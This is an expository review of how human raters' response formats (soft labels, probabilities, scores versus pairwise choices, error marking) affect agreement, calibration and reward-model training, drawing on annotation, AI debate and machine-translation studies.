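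Interval ratings can distinguish doubt that raters share from firm disagreement between them. In *Contextual Intelligent Decisions* (Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues, 2022), 93 road-haulage professionals marked intervals on a nine-point scale to show how 31 factors, such as bad weather, affect truck driving. The researchers combined each profession's intervals into a curve whose height at any point is the share of intervals that include it. If three people all answer "1 to 5", the curve is flat at full height across that range, but if they answer "1", "3" and "5", it has separate spikes at a third of that height.

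However, to adjust automated assessments of drivers, Mase and colleagues reduced the combined curve for each factor to one number, such as 2.45 for high time pressure. The final score therefore no longer showed how uncertain the experts were or how much they disagreed.

### What a unanimous label can hide

Suppose ten raters each think there is a 51% chance that a chatbot answer is harmful. If each must pick one option, all ten pick "harmful", which gives a hard label, meaning one that assigns 100% to a single category. If they report probabilities instead, their average is a soft label of 51% harmful and 49% harmless.

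The raters were at most barely convinced, although the hard label looks like strong evidence. If their probabilities are accurate, a model that learns to assign 100% probability to "harmful" in such cases will have an average Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a model that assigns 51%. Asking a thousand similar raters would make the hard label look more secure but would not correct this overconfidence.

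Forced choices preserve more information when raters' beliefs vary. If their probabilities that a case is harmful follow a bell curve centered on 51% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 58% will pick "harmful". The split then shows that the case is close, as in Thurstone's model.

Reward models for chatbots rely on standard preference modeling, which, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), treats one annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If every annotator slightly prefers the same answer and always picks it, the labels will show a near-certain preference even though each person's preference is slight.

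Averaging raters' probabilities can hide whether they disagree or are unsure. If five raters are certain that an answer is harmful and five are certain that it is harmless, their average is 50%, the same as for ten raters who have no idea. A clearer policy might settle the disagreement, while more evidence might help the unsure raters. A project has to keep the individual reports to tell these cases apart.

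### Soft labels from a few annotators

The best-known attempt to collect soft labels from individuals is *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), which used CIFAR-10, a set of small, blurry photographs in ten categories such as frog, truck and airplane. An earlier project had collected hard labels from about 51 people per image and used the split in their answers as a soft label. Collins and colleagues wanted similar information from fewer people.

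They recruited 248 annotators and obtained 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, or about six per image. Most of the images were ones on which the earlier annotators had disagreed. For each image, a participant gave

- the most probable category, with a probability from 0 to 100;
- optionally, the second most probable category, with its own probability;
- any categories that the image definitely did not show.

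The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. This may have encouraged more thoughtful answers, but it also makes an answer of "70%" harder to interpret, because the number can reflect both a person's own doubt and their prediction of how much others would disagree.

Participants' probabilities often added up to less than 100%. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the simplest way to handle the remaining 10% would be to spread it evenly over the other eight categories, at 1.25% each. The main method spread it only over the other categories the participant had not ruled out. If those were ship and airplane, each would get 5%. When someone had assigned the full 100% but left other categories open, the researchers still gave those categories a small share.

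Collins and colleagues removed participants who did any of the following more than twice: entered a number outside the permitted range, ruled out a category they had just called probable, or gave no probability for their first choice. Participants who made only one such mistake stayed in if they matched the original CIFAR-10 labels at least 75% of the time. Low accuracy alone didn't disqualify anyone, since the original label for a blurry image may be wrong.

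The researchers then trained image classifiers on the labels. They measured loss on other images from the 51-person dataset, where a lower loss means the classifier's probabilities were closer to the spread of human answers. When each training step used one randomly chosen person's label, the loss was 1.28 with the six-person soft labels and 1.29 with the 51-person hard labels. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, so by this measure, soft labels from six people worked about as well as hard labels from 51.

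### The cost in time

The saving disappears when measured in working time. A soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a hard label about 1.8 seconds, so the cost per image is

6 × 32 = 192 seconds for soft labels

51 × 1.8 = 92 seconds for hard labels

The number of annotators fell by 88%, but total time roughly doubled, from about 26 hours to 53 for 1,000 images. The comparison is slightly unfair to soft labels because it leaves out the earlier annotators' training. On the other hand, fewer than 51 hard labels might have worked just as well.

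Collins and colleagues also tested labels built from only part of each answer. They estimated how long these partial answers would take by assuming that each of the five entries on the form took equally long.

| What each person provides | People per image | Total time per image | Loss (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 51 | 92 s | 1.29 (±0.08) |
| Two categories, probabilities and exclusions | 6 | 192 s | 1.28 (±0.06) |
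| Two categories without probabilities | 6 | 77 s | 1.30 (±0.06) |
| One category with a probability | 6 | 77 s | 1.32 (±0.08) |

The shorter versions would take about 16% less time than 51 hard labels, and their losses are within the margin of error. But nobody filled in the shorter forms, and people might answer them differently. Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities improve training, but the table barely supports this. The gap was larger on their own held-out soft labels, at 2.45 without probabilities and 2.36 with all the information, but it was still within the margin of error.

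The difference in time between soft and hard labels could be very different for long AI outputs. Suppose reading a report takes ten minutes, a hard label adds two seconds and a soft label adds 30. Six soft labels would take 63 minutes, and 51 hard labels would take about eight and a half hours. This assumes that six soft labels could also replace 51 hard ones for text, which the image experiment can't establish.

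### "Yes", "no" or "unsure"

If numerical probabilities add so little, a simpler response format might be enough. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people judge images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. They avoided numerical probabilities because people are often poorly calibrated, and "select all that apply" because people tend to stop at the first plausible option. In their main weighting, a "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5. Someone who answers "yes" to 1, "unsure" to 7 and "no" to the rest contributes a soft label of 67% for 1 and 33% for 7.

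The experiment also corrected a weakness in earlier comparisons between soft labels and a dataset's original labels. Asking several people about an image can reveal doubt, but it can also change the most popular answer, and a model may improve simply because the new answer is right. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore trained models on the original labels, the new majority answers and the new soft labels.

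The separation mattered most for a set of computer-generated, deliberately ambiguous digits, where the new majority answer differed from the original label for about a third of the images. On images that divided the annotators, switching from the original labels to the new majority answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Switching from majority answers to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On ordinary handwritten digits that divided the annotators, soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points, while relabeling made little difference.

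These gains came from about six raters per image, who gave no numerical probabilities. The models trained on soft labels also matched the spread of human answers much better, though this test favored them because it used the same kind of soft label they were trained on. Digits are also unusually simple to label. A rater can consider all ten possibilities in seconds, but a chatbot answer may have many possible flaws, and the rater may not think of the one that matters.

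### Probabilities from judges of AI debates

Debate experiments use material closer to difficult oversight work. Two debaters, either people or AI systems, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides which is right. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The questions have known answers, so researchers can check the judges' confidence against their accuracy.

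Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After each round, the judge divided 100% between two answers and chose whether to continue. The final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. The logarithmic part is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. The interface showed judges what they would score if either answer were correct. They received hourly pay regardless of their score, but competed on a leaderboard.

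Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human adviser. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped judgments by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This calibration error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies. With GPT-4 in the expert roles, it was 0.16 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies. Judges were consistently overconfident near the top of the scale. In human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

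Such mistakes are expensive under the logarithmic rule. Suppose a judge is right 74% of the time. Always claiming 74% confidence earns an average of −0.83, before the penalty for extra rounds. Always claiming 95% earns

0.74 × (−0.07) + 0.26 × (−4.32) = −1.18

which is worse than the −1 from always answering "50%". The actual judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, or about −1 without the penalty for extra rounds. Although they picked the correct answer three times out of four, their probabilities were worth no more than a coin flip under this rule.

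The experiment had no group that simply picked an answer, so it can't show whether the scoring rule made judges more careful or better calibrated. The debates and consultancies also ran partly in different months with different participants. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later experiment with 21 human judges, found that judges' Brier scores varied less in debates than in consultancies, mainly because judges differed widely when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

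### Later experiments without a scoring rule

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their final Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, and they were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%. They were right in 70% of the debates, so if they had stated 70% confidence in every verdict, they would have scored 0.21, slightly better than they did by varying their confidence.

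The rating scale may be partly responsible for the apparent miscalibration. Someone guessing between "true" and "false" has a 50% chance of being right, but might reasonably rate their confidence as 0. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) labeled 0 "not at all confident" and 100 "extremely confident". Ratings on that scale aren't probabilities, so if answers rated 85 are right 75% of the time, the raters aren't necessarily miscalibrated.

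Confidence ratings can still help sort judgments. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. After the debates, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of the judgments reached 85. An oversight project that accepted only those would have to send nearly three-quarters of its cases for further review, and a quarter of the judgments it accepted would be wrong.

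The same ratings can be used to weight votes. If two judges choose the wrong answer with confidences of 40 and 45 and a third chooses the right one with 90, the right answer wins by 90 to 85. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted votes after debates were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for ordinary majority votes. These percentages are consistent with 72 groups, so weighting probably produced two more correct decisions.

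Probabilities can also reveal shifts in belief that a choice between answers would hide. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants stated a probability before and after questioning a chatbot they knew was usually right. The typical probability they gave to the chatbot's original answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved toward that answer even when it was wrong, though by only about half as much on the log-odds scale.

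Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but their Brier score was worse overall (0.376 compared with 0.329), probably because they moved less toward the chatbot's answer, which was right on three of every four questions. The study offered some participants a bonus if an AI could use their questioning strategies to improve its accuracy. It didn't reward honest probabilities, and Recchia and colleagues found no effect of the bonus offer on calibration.

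### Distributions for chatbot outputs

In all of these debate experiments, judges chose between two answers, one of which was correct. There is little evidence on raters who assign probabilities to the possible quality scores of a language model's output. The closest studies either use material other than language model output or build the distribution by pooling many people's judgments.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely a conclusion was, given a premise. They first practiced on five examples with feedback, and a guide beside the slider suggested what different parts of the scale meant. Each person rated up to 30 conclusions but gave only one probability for each, and they were not evaluating chatbot answers.

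*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of chatbot responses to open-ended questions. Raters marked a strong or weak preference, and they often disagreed about which response was better. The judgments show how the group was divided, but the strong and weak labels only partly show whether an even split came from individual raters' doubt or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

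Some researchers now get probabilities from language models instead of human annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) does this, but also cites evidence that model-generated distributions only partially match human disagreement and vary between models. Pavlovic and colleagues found a worse match for their ambiguous digits, whose original, model-generated labels were almost unrelated to which images people found uncertain.

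## Experiments that rate and compare the same AI outputs

Someone who scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 should also pick A when choosing between them. Researchers can test this by collecting scores and choices on the same outputs and counting how often both favor the same one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this with chatbot responses in *Peering Through Preferences*, and the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Ties account for most of the mismatch, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the format changes the judgment.

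### Scores and choices for 500 pairs

Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote the responses to instructions such as factual questions and short writing tasks. Crowd workers scored 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. Other workers compared the same responses in 500 pairs, picking the better one or calling them equal, an option they were told to use sparingly. Thirteen people worked in each format, and four of them judged each response or pair.

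Bansal and colleagues combined three of the four judgments on each item. They counted the higher-scoring response as the winner and equal scores as a tie. The table shows each combination of results as a share of all pairs.

| | Choices: tie | Choices: A better | Choices: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: A better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: B better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

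The two formats agreed in 40.6% of pairs, where both gave a tie, both favored A or both favored B. In 45.0% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The scores favored one response and the choices favored the other in only 14.2% of pairs.

Some matches would occur by luck. The scores gave a tie in 40.8% of pairs, favored A in 29.1% and favored B in 30.0%, while the choices did so in 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. If the two formats had nothing to do with each other, they would still match on

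0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33

or 33% of pairs. The observed 40.6% is only slightly better, with a kappa of 0.11.

Results from the two formats match least on ties. Responses tied in both formats in 13.3% of pairs, compared with the 12.6% expected by chance, so a tie between two scores hardly predicts that people choosing between the responses will call them equal. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

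Many of the tied scores probably don't mean the responses were equally good. About 80% of responses scored above 4 and many got a perfect 7, so a good response and a slightly better one could easily get the same score. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues also rounded average scores to the nearest whole number. If they did that here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

### How ties affect agreement

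Bansal and colleagues report that people who used the choice format agreed with one another 62.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 40.6% agreement between formats, because it includes half credit when only one side calls a tie and the 40.6% includes none. With half credit, agreement between formats rises to 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement between formats | Expected by chance | Kappa |
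|---|---|---|---|
| No credit if only one format gives a tie | 40.6% | 33% | 0.11 |
| Half credit if only one format gives a tie | 63.1% | 56% | 0.16 |
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 65.8% | 50% | 0.32 |

The same data can therefore support a claim of 41% or 66% agreement. The last row covers only 41.5% of the pairs, probably the ones with the clearest differences.

When agreement was scored the same way, people using different formats agreed about as often (63.1%) as people using the same one (62.7%). The two figures still aren't fully comparable, because the 62.7% compares one person with the majority of three others, while the 63.1% compares two groups of three. Groups are less noisy than individuals, so two groups of choosers would probably have agreed more often than 62.7%. Switching formats may have reduced agreement somewhat, but by far less than the difference between 40.6% and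 62.7%.

A tie option can raise or lower agreement between raters. Suppose two raters see no difference between the outputs in the same 20 of 100 pairs. With a tie option, they agree on all 20. Under forced choice, they have to guess and will agree on about ten. Now suppose they agree about which output is better in all 100 pairs, but one rater calls a tie in the 25 pairs where the difference is small, and the other never calls a tie. Adding the option then lowers their agreement from 100% to 75%. The option helps when raters share a standard for what counts as equal, so instructions need to define one.

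### Noise or a different opinion

Because different people scored the responses and chose between them, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from differences between the people. Several of its results suggest that much of the mismatch between formats is noise on close pairs. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats favored the same response, but by only 1.28 points when they favored different ones. The people choosing also disagreed with each other more on pairs where the formats didn't match.

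Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw both responses and scored each from 1 to 7. When converted into winners and ties, these scores disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs with the scores people gave when they saw one response at a time. Scores and choices had disagreed about as often. Either the judgments were so noisy that any two sets would differ this much, or seeing both responses together matters more than whether the rater enters a number or a choice.

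Some of the written explanations suggest that people who chose between responses used different standards from people who scored them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named PersonX and PersonY once each. Neither response contained a blank. Response 1 was a question about which of the two people was better at peeling oranges, while Response 2 was a longer story about them sharing an orange, followed by a question and its answer. Two of the three people who chose between the responses preferred the story, and one of them called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the responses separately checked them against the instruction and gave the story a 2 and the other response a 4.

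As in the preference reversals with bets, the format may have changed which feature people noticed. Someone who sees a single response can compare it only with the instruction, whereas someone who sees two failures may pick the livelier one. However, the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people reward density when they score responses and accuracy when they choose between them. Examples like this one can show that the standards differ, but not which way they usually differ.

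### Testing a model in the format that trained it

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the mismatch was only noise, in which case the evaluation format wouldn't systematically favor one model over another. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo supply about 24,600 scores and 46,500 choices, then trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices. For 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

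When people judged by choosing, Alpaca's responses won 33.9% of the time without selection. Using the reward model trained on scores to select responses raised the win rate to 39.2%, and using the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 5.0 points for the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 points for the one trained on choices.

A developer who evaluated with choices would conclude that training on choices works better, while one who evaluated with scores would see little difference. The scores don't show a true reversal, because a win rate based on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about four points.

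The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as the judge, in a repeat with a different type of reward model.

| Evaluation format | Win rate after training on scores | Win rate after training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Choices | 43.9% | 47.3% |

Each response format favored the model trained on labels in that format. The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into choices before training, so that both reward models learned in the same way. The difference must therefore come from the labels rather than the training method. But GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels as well as the evaluations, so any quirk in how it scores or chooses would appear in both. The human result doesn't have this problem, but it supports only half of the pattern.

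### The same experts in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 specialists in Chinese painting use both formats, which removes the main weakness of the crowd-worker experiment. The specialists judged 150 paintings rather than AI outputs, but paintings, like chatbot answers, have no objectively correct score.

The experts worked in three panels of five, each with 50 paintings. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and coloration. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same dimensions, with ties allowed.

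| | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each expert's ranking with the panel's | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Average correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Kappa on the same 612 pairs | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Total working time | 7 hours | 108 hours |

Choices produced more agreement on every measure. The advantage was largest for overall quality and for artistic conception, which are harder to define than coloration. Response styles explain part of the difference in agreement. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of scores an expert placed at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Their scoring varied this much even though they had all studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time.

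The correlations exaggerate the advantage of comparison because each expert gave a painting one score per dimension but saw it in about 24 comparisons. The kappas are a fairer measure because the scores were first converted into winners on the same pairs, and the gap between the kappas is modest. The order of the tasks may also have favored comparison, because the experts already knew the paintings when they started comparing them.

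Scoring was a much more efficient use of the experts' time. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, scores from nine experts per panel would be about as reliable as choices from five. The nine would need about 13 hours in total, compared with 108 hours for the five making choices. However, the experts made more comparisons than necessary. With the ten comparisons per item that Kinnear and colleagues recommend, the comparisons would have taken about 18 hours, but the rankings would have been less precise.

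The experts also differed in how they used the choice format. Some never declared a tie, while one declared ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with their panel. Two experts at these extremes could give the same answer on at most 74.3% of pairs, even if they never disagreed about which painting was better. Every expert picked painting A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). Either the order within pairs wasn't random or painting A's position on the screen gave it an advantage.

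Zhao, Lin and colleagues recommend using ratings and comparisons together. They chose a few paintings that the experts had scored almost identically as anchors, then used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them, which gives the ranking an interpretable scale. Two statistical methods for placing the paintings produced scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with anchors, compared with 0.28 without them.

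### Repeating the same choice

Two people who don't agree with their own earlier judgments can't reliably agree with each other, whatever the format. The painting experts each repeated 30 comparisons, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Longer gaps and less expert raters lower the rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, chatbot users who returned after three days gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

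These users could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as not repeating the choice. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who answered at random with that tie rate would pick the original side only 41% of the time. Users repeated their "slightly better" answers 58.6% of the time, so even those answers carried some information.

A simple model shows how noisy a single choice is. Ignore ties and suppose that each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability p, independently each time. The two sessions then agree with probability

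p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. A repeat rate of 68% therefore means that about one choice in five goes against the person's own settled preference.

Two people with identical preferences and this much noise would also agree on only 68% of pairs. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, scores and choices agreed on 66% of pairs when both produced a winner. Noise could explain a mismatch of that size even if the format changed nobody's opinion, although combining three judgments per item should have removed some of the noise.

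*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on only 291 of the 673 pairs with a winner, those where one output was judged "much better", because the "slightly better" choices were less repeatable. Dropping the other pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, since a reward model that does well on clear cases may do much worse on close ones.

### Scores, marked errors and comparisons in machine translation

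Machine translation researchers have spent two decades looking for a better response format, mostly through WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format changed. Raters first scored fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. In 2007 the organizers switched to ranking five translations at a time, hoping raters would agree more, and in 2016 they adopted direct assessment, in which raters score each translation from 0 to 100.

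Direct assessment is reliable when each translation gets at least 15 judgments. But as systems improved, high-quality human translations began to score below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. A formula then turns the errors into a score.

Song and colleagues compared three formats on the same news translations, from Chinese to English and from English to German. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two, with "about the same" as an option. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement in the table, corrects for chance agreement like kappa but works for any number of raters.

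| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing between translations without marking errors barely improved agreement. Agreement rose most when raters marked errors in the German translations side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes raters decide what is wrong with each translation, while raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

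Marking errors one translation at a time creates false differences. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, raters who saw them separately marked it consistently 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw the two together. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. If a rater marks a shared error in only one translation, the other seems better, which helps explain why ties were rare when raters saw translations separately.

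Consistency also rose for translations that raters had not seen side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English. Comparing translations may have sharpened the raters' standards in general, but practice could also explain the gain, because the raters had marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024.

The formats matched on only 54% to 65% of individual translation pairs, but all three produced the same order for nine of the ten pairs of systems, and the exception was not statistically significant. Random disagreements largely cancel out over a hundred or more translations. Plain choices are therefore enough for ranking systems, and Song and colleagues estimate that they cost about a third less than marking errors. The choice of format matters more for developers who train on the individual judgments, because the labels would differ noticeably between formats.

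### Scoring several outputs at once

Raters can also score an output while looking at others. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Contrastive ESA*) had professional translators mark errors in English–Japanese translations and score each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. Disagreement is the average difference in points between two scores for the same translation.

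| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated paragraph | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations together. Raters then worked 31% faster, because they read the source text only once for all three, and they disagreed with one another less. They were no more consistent with their own earlier scores.

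The time saved is a more convincing benefit of showing three translations at once than the gain in agreement, which may not mean that the scores separate good translations from bad ones any better. With three translations on the screen, disagreement between raters fell by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores shrank by a similar proportion, 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. Rankings based on part of the data matched the full ranking about equally well with one translation on the screen (0.80) and with three (0.81).

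Clearer instructions helped nearly as much as the extra translations. In a smaller trial where raters still scored one translation at a time instead of comparing several, Zouhar and colleagues replaced a continuous slider with steps of five points, described what each range of scores meant and added a tutorial. Disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and raters marked 3.5 errors per paragraph instead of 2.8.

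Neighboring outputs influenced scores only slightly. A translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. Evaluators can cancel this out by randomizing which translations appear together. WMT (2026) planned to use contrastive human evaluation for all systems in its 2026 competition. WMT also says that its competition for automatic metrics ranks metrics by how closely they match the resulting human scores. Any bias in the format would therefore carry over to the choice of metric.

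More demanding comparisons can reduce agreement between annotators. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries. They then used a new interface to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Average kappa for the top pick fell from 0.59 to 0.46, but was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The documents, the interface and the task all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to ranking alone.

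The choice of items can affect agreement as much as the choice of format. Gooding and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. A format tested on easy pairs will look better than one tested on hard pairs, so experiments need to test both formats on the same outputs.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

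Most of these studies judge a format by how well raters agree, but raters can agree because they share a bias. Suppose that a judgment has three independent parts: the output's true quality, a taste that all raters share, such as a liking for polished prose, and each rater's own error. If placing outputs side by side reduces individual error but draws attention to polish, the variances might change like this:

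| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from true quality | 5 | 5 |
| Variance from shared taste | 1 | 3 |
| Variance from individual error | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one rater with true quality | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of a very large panel with true quality | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but a single rater's judgments are no more accurate. For a large panel, the format with more agreement is less accurate, because averaging removes individual error but not the raters' shared taste. Shared biases therefore matter more than noise when a project combines many judgments per output, and agreement statistics don't measure the size of those biases.

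The numbers above are invented, but the translation results are similarly uncertain. When Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three translations at once instead of one, the raters agreed more and marked about a fifth fewer errors. They may have stopped marking harmless phrases as errors, or read less carefully and missed real ones. The study had no list of the actual errors to check against, so it is unclear which happened.

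The professional human translation also changed rank, from fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time to third when they saw three. The higher rank could be more accurate, since direct assessment had undervalued human translators. But the human translation was only about one point behind third place in the one-at-a-time format, so the change could also be due to chance.

Length had no visible effect in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, although a shared preference for this surface feature is often suspected. The responses people chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. These responses were short, so people might still prefer longer ones when answers run to several pages. They might also prefer confident or lively responses.

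### Checks against an outside standard

Song and colleagues come closest to showing that comparison reveals real mistakes. Raters marked a greater number of serious accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations when they saw two side by side. Part of the increase came from raters reclassifying style or terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that the same raters had not marked at all when seeing one translation at a time. The proportions of error types hardly changed for German, so the benefit may depend on how hard it is to notice a mistake without a second version.

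The painting study could also partly check its rankings, because the experts had discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. Rankings from choices put three paintings from different tiers in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings from scores. This is better evidence than agreement between individuals, but the tiers are still the experts' collective opinion and would reflect any taste they shared.

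The two formats can be tested more firmly when the correct answers are known. In crowdsourcing tasks with known answers, Shah and colleagues found that direct choices usually contained fewer errors than choices derived from scores. None of the experiments here that collected both ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses or translations had a full set of verified answers. Bansal and colleagues describe one factual question with a correct and an incorrect response. The error was short and obvious, and either format was enough to identify the correct response, which scored far higher.

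A harder test would use long answers with planted errors, such as a wrong dosage in otherwise sound medical advice. Researchers would randomly assign people to score the answers or compare them, give both groups the same total time, and count how often each group preferred the correct version. They would also need pairs in which the flawed answer is better written, because only those pairs can distinguish raters who noticed the error from raters who chose the better prose.

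## Training experiments on how labels shape reward models

A reward model fits all the labels it gets, including the mistaken ones, and the chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. The harm from mistaken labels depends more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern than on how many there are.

### Random errors

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but carelessness reverses 20% of labels at random. The share of labels that favor A is then

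0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If 90% of labels favor A, randomly flipping 20% of all labels lowers that share to 74%. The gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but A still scores higher. In general, a flip rate of f turns a true share p into f + (1 − 2f)p. This rises with p as long as f is below 50%, so with enough labels, random flips don't change which answer scores higher.

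Flipped labels distort the sizes of the reward gaps. With 20% flips, the gap for a true preference of 60% shrinks by about two-fifths (from 0.41 to 0.24), while the gap for a preference of 99% shrinks by more than two-thirds (from 4.60 to 1.35). The gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however one-sided the true preference is. Strong preferences therefore count for too little when training has to trade one prompt off against another.

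With random flips, a project also needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to find the winner of a nearly even pair with the same confidence, because the observed share is only 60% as far from one half as the true share (1/0.6² ≈ 2.8).

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of random errors by replacing some labels in a real dataset with random ones from a seven-level scale. Replacing half the labels made about 21% of all labels favor the wrong answer. Their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. When every label was random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to guessing.

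### Errors tied to a feature

Now suppose the shorter answer is better, but 20% of judgments come from raters who don't read closely and choose the longer one.

| True preference for the shorter answer | Observed with 20% random flips | Observed if 20% of judgments go to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 72% |
| 70% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 55% | 53% | 44% |

The two kinds of error do similar damage to clear preferences, but the length bias reverses close ones (any true preference below 62.5%), no matter how many labels a project collects.

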